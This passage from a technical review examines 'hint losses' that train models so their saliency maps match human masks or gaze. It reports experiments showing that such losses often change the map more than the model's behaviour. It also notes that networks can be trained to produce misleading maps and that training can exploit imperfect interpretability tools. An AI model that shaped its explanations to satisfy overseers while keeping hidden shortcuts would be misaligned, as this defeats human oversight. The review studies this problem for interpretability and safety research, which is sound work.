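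Luo and colleagues also increased attention to the image in trained models, while reducing attention to the system prompt, and gained 1 to 2 points. Wang and colleagues increased attention to the image in Qwen3.5-4B and gained nothing. The type of image may explain the difference. A geometry diagram contains little besides the evidence, so extra attention to the image usually falls on the evidence, whereas in a 4K photograph most of it may fall on something irrelevant.

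### The Gaze-Guided Reasoner: which fixations to use

People's eye movements could replace the boxes, but people also search, check and look again at things they have forgotten. Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, tested how much of this a model should copy. They recorded the gaze of 58 people over 7,109 trials of reading charts, counting objects and searching images. They added the gaze to written reasoning, with no loss on attention weights.

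A large model received the image, the question and the person's fixations (the points where the eyes rested), and wrote reasoning with image coordinates for its steps. The researchers filtered out wrong answers and poor reasoning, then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on the remaining texts. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning, which used no gaze data and rewarded correct answers and a valid format.

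The table gives average accuracy across six benchmarks, in per cent. Gaze match measures how well the coordinates in the model's reasoning predict where people looked. It is measured in bits per fixation, and a score of 0 is no better than a uniform guess.

| Source of the coordinates | Accuracy, supervised | Gaze match, supervised | Accuracy, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gaze, large model's own choice | 64.2 | 0.71 | 68.8 |
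| Every fixation | 55.9 | 1.04 | 65.3 |
| Every fixation, shuffled between examples | 55.8 | 0.01 | not run |
| Selected fixations only | 62.8 | 0.82 | 67.3 |
| Gaze as a suggestion | 65.3 | 0.84 | 68.8 |

Selecting fixations improved accuracy by 6.9 points over using all of them. When the large model had to explain every fixation, its reasoning often revisited the same places, and the smaller model learned to produce confused, repetitive reasoning. In this condition, real gaze gave no better accuracy than gaze from another example, although it made the model's coordinates more like people's.

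Even training with selected fixations gave lower accuracy than training without gaze. Only the last version, the Gaze-Guided Reasoner, which lets the large model ignore fixations and add its own locations, did better than training without gaze. Its 1.1-point advantage disappeared after reinforcement learning. The added freedom may not explain all of its lead over selected fixations, because the large model wrote its texts in one step but used three steps for the versions with every fixation or selected ones. Sarch and colleagues shuffled the gaze only for the version with every fixation, so they did not test whether the Gaze-Guided Reasoner's gain depended on having the right person's gaze for the right image.

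Gaze had a more lasting effect on the locations the model cited. After reinforcement learning, 84.1% of the Gaze-Guided Reasoner's coordinates were on or near the object it was describing, compared with 79.8% for the model trained without gaze. Another AI model judged these matches and agreed with human raters in 87–90% of the cases they checked.

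## A controlled test of what the loss changes: the model or its map

A hint loss is meant to change what a network bases its answers on, but many of the studies so far checked this with only one or two measurements, often of the same map that the loss had trained. Dembinsky and colleagues took four measurements of every network. They also built the images themselves, so they knew where the shortcut was, how often it agreed with the label, and which pixels belonged to the object.

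### Clothes on photographs

Each image shows a grey item of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset with ten classes such as shirts and boots, pasted onto a CIFAR-10 photograph. A program resized and rotated the item and put it in a random place. The network has to name the item, and the hint is a mask of the item's pixels. The training images contain one of three shortcuts:

- A patch is a coloured square in the upper left corner.
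- With a background shortcut, the kind of photograph goes with the kind of clothing, so that shirts might usually appear on ships.
- A colour cast is a tint over the whole image, including the clothing.

The shortcut agrees with the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images, depending on the shortcut's strength. At the highest strength, a network that used only the shortcut would be right 95% of the time on similar images, but 10% of the time on test images with random shortcuts.

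The researchers trained an 18-layer ResNet and a pretrained vision transformer, adding the four VisFIS objectives one at a time and then all together. The sufficiency objective adds training images that show only the clothing, and the uncertainty objective adds images with the clothing covered. Invariance and alignment are losses on the input gradient. For each objective, the researchers tried five values of λ between 0.05 and 1, trained five networks with each value, and reported medians.

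### The four measurements

Shifted accuracy is the share of correct answers when the shortcuts are random.

Reliance is a network's accuracy on images reduced to only the clothing minus its accuracy on images reduced to only the shortcut. A network that gets 85% of the first kind right and 30% of the second scores 55 points. The score can rise even when a network gets worse at both, so the researchers also report the two accuracies.

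Plausibility is the share of saliency that falls on the clothing. The researchers measured it for six kinds of map: the input gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion, LIME, SmoothGrad and SHAP. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image. SHAP works like LIME but weights the altered copies of the image differently.

Faithfulness comes from a removal test. A program replaces 5% of the pixels at a time, starting with the most salient, and checks after each step whether the network still predicts the same class. It then does the same starting with the least salient pixels. With Mᵢ for the first run and Lᵢ for the second, each equal to 1 if the prediction is unchanged after step i and 0 otherwise, the score is

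Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) × ((n − i + 1)/n)³

where n is the number of steps, here 20. The weight is 1 at the first step and only 0.17 at the tenth. A map therefore scores well if removing its top few pixels changes the answer and removing its bottom few does not.

### What each loss changed

Without hints, a stronger shortcut raised accuracy on ordinary test images and lowered it on shifted ones, especially for patches and colour casts. The table summarises what the hints changed in the ResNet.

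| Objective | Shifted accuracy | Reliance on the clothing | Plausibility | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Up to 4.8 points higher on average | Clearest increase | Modest gains | Often lower |
| Uncertainty | Rarely higher | Mixed | No consistent gain | No clear pattern |
| Invariance and alignment | At most 1.6 points higher on average | Small, irregular increases | Up to 14 points higher on average | Higher for some gradient maps |

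Sufficiency training helped most with patches and with strong background shortcuts. The network was most prone to rely on patches. Even when the patch agreed with the label only half the time, the network trained without hints did better on images with only the patch than on images with only the clothing. Sufficiency training made the network better at recognising the clothing alone and less able to guess the label from the shortcut alone.

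Dembinsky and colleagues did not run a random-hint control, but the hints brought no noteworthy gain on images without a shortcut, so general regularisation is unlikely to explain the improvement. Gains in shifted accuracy often came with losses on ordinary test images, where the shortcut still works.

Combining all four objectives worked best in the VisFIS experiments on questions about images. In this test, the combination helped with some patches but often reduced ordinary accuracy, and it did not reliably keep the gains of the best single objective. The researchers reused the λ values they had chosen for each objective separately, so better tuning might improve the combination. The transformer gave similar results, but it already did better without hints, so it had less room to improve.

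As with the X-rays, accuracy and the maps did not change together. Sufficiency training mostly changed the network's behaviour, while the losses on the map mostly changed the map.

### Why colour casts resisted correction

Cutting a shirt out of a photograph with a mask leaves the shirt's tint unchanged. In the strongest setting, colour still predicts the label for 95% of the cut-out copies, so sufficiency training further encourages the network to use colour.

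The losses on the map have the same weakness. Suppose the network predicts

w₁s + w₂t + w₃u

where s is the shape of the clothing, t is the tint on the clothing and u is the tint on the background. Invariance pushes w₃ to zero because u lies outside the mask. But t and u are equal in every image, so the network can add the old value of w₃ to w₂. All of its saliency is then on the clothing, and its predictions are exactly the same as before, on training images and shifted test images alike.

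Uncertainty training looks more promising, because the tint remains on the background when the clothing is covered, so the network must learn not to base its answer on the tint. But the researchers covered the clothing with a circle, and a network could learn to lower its confidence whenever it detects a circle. In the VisFIS experiments, the same objective taught a network to lower its confidence whenever objects were missing.

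### Choosing λ by shifted accuracy

For each objective and type of image, the researchers selected the λ with the highest shifted accuracy and reported that same accuracy, which inflates the results for every method. If λ had no effect and the five medians differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of the five would be about 0.6 points too high on average.

A bias of that size matters little for a gain of 4.8 points, but it could account for much of a gain of 1.6. In practice, someone without shifted test images must also choose λ another way. When Dembinsky and colleagues selected λ by reliance, plausibility or faithfulness instead, a different objective could perform best, and improving one measure did not reliably improve the others.

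### How a map can improve while the model does not

Consider a network whose output is

y = σ(20x − 10), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

and x is 1 if an image has a patch and 0 if it doesn't. The output is 0.00005 without the patch and 0.99995 with it, so the patch completely determines the answer. The slope is 5 halfway between, at x = 0.5, but only about 0.0009 at x = 0 and x = 1. If those are the only values in the training images, a penalty on the squared gradient is less than one millionth. Training has almost no reason to change the network.

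This is saturation, the same problem as with y = min(x, 1) in the first section. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* points out that guided backpropagation, the map used by ATCON and SGQN, also has this problem.

Dembinsky and colleagues scale each gradient map so that its values add up to one, which prevents the network from lowering the loss by shrinking all its gradients. It does not prevent saturation. Suppose the output also depends slightly on the clothing, m:

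y = σ(20x − 10) + 0.01m

With x = 1 and m = 1, different methods give these scores:

| Method | Patch | Clothing | Share on the clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.0009 | 0.01 | 92% |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 20% |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Setting the input to zero | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1% |

The input gradient suggests that this network relies almost entirely on the clothing, but removing the patch changes its output 100 times as much as removing the clothing. Integrated gradients show the network's reliance on the patch as long as the sum has enough steps. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that integrated gradients with a single step are as vulnerable to saturation as the plain gradient.

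A one-layer network could not produce this mismatch. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) analyses such a network, f(x) = H(w · x), whose gradient is H′(w · x) multiplied by the weights w. Flattening H scales down the whole map but leaves each input's share unchanged. The shares can change only if the weights do, which also changes the model. The example above can produce the mismatch because it processes the patch and the clothing through separate functions, which a deep network can also do.

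Heo and colleagues observed a related effect in trained networks, on their images of digits with a decoy in one half. The typical gradient on the decoy was 0.0023 in the network trained with the gradient penalty and 6.7 in the one trained on worst-case changes to the decoy. But the penalty had also shrunk the gradient on the digit, so the penalized network was more sensitive to the decoy relative to the digit. Its decoy gradient was 0.26 times its digit gradient, compared with 0.05 times in the other network.

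### Why some maps improved more than others

The gains in plausibility were similar for input gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. They were smaller and less consistent for occlusion, LIME and SHAP.

The three maps that improved together are all computed from input gradients, taken at the image, near it or along a path to it. If training lowers the background gradient at thousands of images, it will usually lower the gradient at nearby inputs too. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP use no derivatives. They hide parts of the image and record how the output changes, so they can detect a dependence that appears only when the input changes a lot.

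*One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting, 2023) found the same division on Decoy MNIST. Penalising input gradients during training reduced the saliency score on the patch from 41.3% to zero for integrated gradients too, while Grad-CAM and LIME still gave the patch some saliency. The integrated gradients score may have fallen so far because the path from a black image to a bright patch passes through the darker patches of other digits, where training had also penalised the gradient.

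A penalty on Grad-CAM produced the opposite pattern. It reduced the patch's score to 1.5% for Grad-CAM but only to 11.9% for input gradients and 21.0% for integrated gradients. Penalising both Grad-CAM and input gradients brought all three scores below 4%, but the patch still scored 29.6% under LIME. All of these networks had at least 97% test accuracy, so they could hardly have been relying on the patch.

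LIME's remaining score therefore doesn't prove that the hints failed. Part of the gap between methods may come from how coarse their maps are. Dembinsky and colleagues computed occlusion maps by blanking out 12 × 12 pixel squares. A square that overlaps the edge of a shirt gives saliency to pixels on both sides of the edge, even if the network uses only the shirt. Disagreement between maps is a reason to test the network's behaviour, as the reliance measurement does.

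### Why faithfulness followed neither

With the strongest background shortcut, sufficiency training raised both shifted accuracy and reliance on the clothing, but faithfulness fell for all six maps. With the strongest patch shortcut, the combined objectives improved shifted accuracy, reliance on the clothing and plausibility, but faithfulness fell again. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training moved the maps further towards the clothing than it moved the network's behaviour. A map for the original network could be very faithful because it highlighted the patch.

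Another possible reason is the scoring formula. A network that uses only a small patch may change its answer at the first step of the removal test, while one that uses a whole shirt may keep its answer until more than 15% of the pixels are gone. The first three steps carry 2.59 of the total weight of 5.51, so the second network can reach at most 53% of the maximum score, however accurate its map is. Learning to use more of the object could therefore lower the score without making the map worse.

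The way a test removes pixels can also affect how well it separates a saliency method from a random order. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared saliency methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. The study removed the most salient parts first and calculated the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better. When the parts were painted black, Grad-CAM scored 0.347, barely better than the 0.355 for a random order. When they were excluded from the transformer's attention instead, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the random order scored 0.512.

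Poolpol and colleagues think that blacking out parts of an image makes it too unlike the images the network was trained on. CAMAL's reported gain in faithfulness also came from a test with black pixels, so the same doubt applies. Dembinsky and colleagues used the average colour instead, and reached similar conclusions when they repeated their test with random noise.

### The same separation in text

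In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) asked whether the gains in studies such as ER-Test came from greater reliance on the highlighted words. They trained a transformer on SST, the short film-review excerpts, with a loss on the attention weights of its final layer. They checked the model's reliance on those words with methods that the loss had not trained, including DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through all the layers.

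In the table, plausibility is the percentage chance that a highlighted word scores higher than an unhighlighted one. The last two columns give F1 scores. All figures are averages over 15 runs.

| Training | Plausibility, attention | Plausibility, DecompX | SST, ordinary test | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 35.6 | 57.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 |
| Attention loss | 78.6 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 93.1 |
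| Attention rollout, loss kept very low | 63.2 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 89.6 |
| Gradient × input, loss kept very low | 63.9 | 64.8 | 91.6 | 75.8 |

The attention loss more than doubled the plausibility of the attention weights but barely changed DecompX's map. The weights became more plausible only in the final layer, where a highlighted position can already contain information from other words, as in the earlier two-word example. The score on long film reviews still rose by 2.1 points, but probably not because the model relied more on the highlighted words. Some of the gain came from having fewer bad runs.

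Ferreira and colleagues also applied the hint loss to two maps that depend on every layer: the gradient multiplied by the input, and attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of successive layers. With ordinary training, the loss hardly changed even the map it was applied to, so they required it to stay close to its lowest achievable value. Other maps then moved towards the highlights too, which suggests that the network relied more on the highlighted words. But the network became less accurate on both the ordinary and the shifted tests.

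These experiments cover one model and one task, so the right amount of reliance on highlights may differ for other models and tasks. They show that the map and the score on shifted data can both improve without one improvement causing the other.

### What a trained map is evidence of

Dembinsky and colleagues interpret their results through Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Agreement between an ordinary network's map and a mask is informative about the network because training didn't target that agreement directly. A hint loss does target it, so the agreement is no longer informative in the same way.

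An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose that without a hint loss, the map is centred on the object in 90% of the networks that use the object and 20% of those that use a shortcut. Seeing such a map then multiplies the odds that the network uses the object by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. If the figures are 95% and 80% after training on the map, the same map multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.8 ≈ 1.2.

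Finding out what a trained network relies on therefore requires a method that was not part of its training. The most direct method is to test the network on shifted or reduced images. If a map is the only option, a map from a different family gives better evidence than one closely related to the trained map. In the example with σ, SmoothGrad would still have put a fifth of its saliency on the clothing, while setting the inputs to zero attributed 1% to the clothing.

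*The XAI alignment problem* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) argues against using plausibility as a goal at all, because optimising explanations for it can be harmful. People can also deliberately train networks to produce misleading maps.

Dembinsky and colleagues think losses on maps can still work when the hint has a causal basis, and cite a study of cracks in materials that derived its hints from the stress around the crack tip. A mask that a person draws around an object is a weaker guide, since it shows where the object is but not which of its features the network should use.

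### Pope's case for training a model to fit its map

Quintin Pope originally thought that a saliency method should be correct whatever the network's weights. After reviewing the research on hint losses, he concluded that it is probably a good idea to train the network so that the method describes it better. He argues that training can presumably make a network harder to interpret, and that ordinary training is unlikely to produce the most interpretable network possible, so there should be room to improve.

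If a map is accurate, disturbing the parts with low saliency should affect the output less than disturbing those with high saliency. Pope has in mind a loss that trains the network to behave this way. He acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee a correct map, but he thinks it rules out many clearly incorrect ones.

*Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, by Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), does this without any hints. At each training step, the method computes the input gradient, makes a copy x̃ of the input in which random values replace the features with the smallest gradients, and minimises

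task loss + λ × KL(f(x) ‖ f(x̃))

The second term trains the network to give the same answer when low-saliency features change, without specifying where the map should point. If a network uses a corner patch, this loss should make the patch stand out more clearly in the map, whereas invariance and alignment would move the saliency away from it. Goodhart's law is therefore less of a concern, because the loss ties the map to the network's behaviour instead of to a person's expectations.

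Ismail and colleagues tested the method on film reviews with a recurrent network. Removing the words with the largest gradients lowered the network's confidence by 0.240, compared with 0.200 after ordinary training. Keeping only those words lowered it by 0.013, compared with 0.042. Both changes suggest a more faithful map, although the second test resembles the training, which also used texts without their less salient words. On a fact-checking task the scores barely changed, and for transformers on artificial time series, most maps were no better at highlighting the features known to matter.

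The researchers also concluded that removal tests may be unreliable unless one knows which replacement value is uninformative. On handwritten digits, where black is the natural background, replacing salient pixels with black lowered accuracy at a different rate from replacing them with the average value. Retraining the network after the replacement gave a third result.

Work by Bhusal and colleagues supports Pope's premise that training affects how readable a map is, but it also shows that a clearer map isn't always better in other ways. They used adversarial training, in which a network learns from images with small changes chosen to cause mistakes. On CIFAR-10, this concentrated the gradient on fewer pixels, raising a sparsity score from 0.49 to 0.68, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 90.9% to 80.5%. The maps also became less stable relative to the network's outputs. Smoothing the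 internal feature maps during training repaired part of this, and 65 people who compared the resulting maps found them more trustworthy. These people judged how the maps looked, so their ratings can't show whether the maps are faithful.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, note that a perfectly stable map can still point to the wrong region. They therefore combine adversarial training with a hint loss, and report higher accuracy on shifted data and better scores in removal tests.

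### A test bed for imperfect interpretability

Pope also has a broader reason to study hint losses. Many AI safety proposals would use interpretability to steer training, so that a system learns to reach its answers in the intended way. These proposals usually rely on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to trace a network's internal computations. When Pope wrote, saliency maps could supervise a full training run, but mechanistic methods could not yet do so.

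He expects many safety researchers to consider saliency maps too crude for this purpose, and accepts that they may be right. But he also expects any mechanistic method that can eventually steer training to be imperfect. Hint losses let researchers practise now with an imperfect tool that training can exploit. Researchers can learn how to measure what an intervention changed in a network and how people can give useful feedback on many examples.

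The clothing experiments show how such a test bed can help. Because the researchers knew the shortcut, they could see that a loss on the map improved the map far more than the behaviour, and that changing the training images worked better. Researchers who steer a large model will rarely know the shortcut. It is also uncertain how far the result would apply to mechanistic methods, because they would constrain the computation itself, while a saliency map describes only which parts of the input matter.
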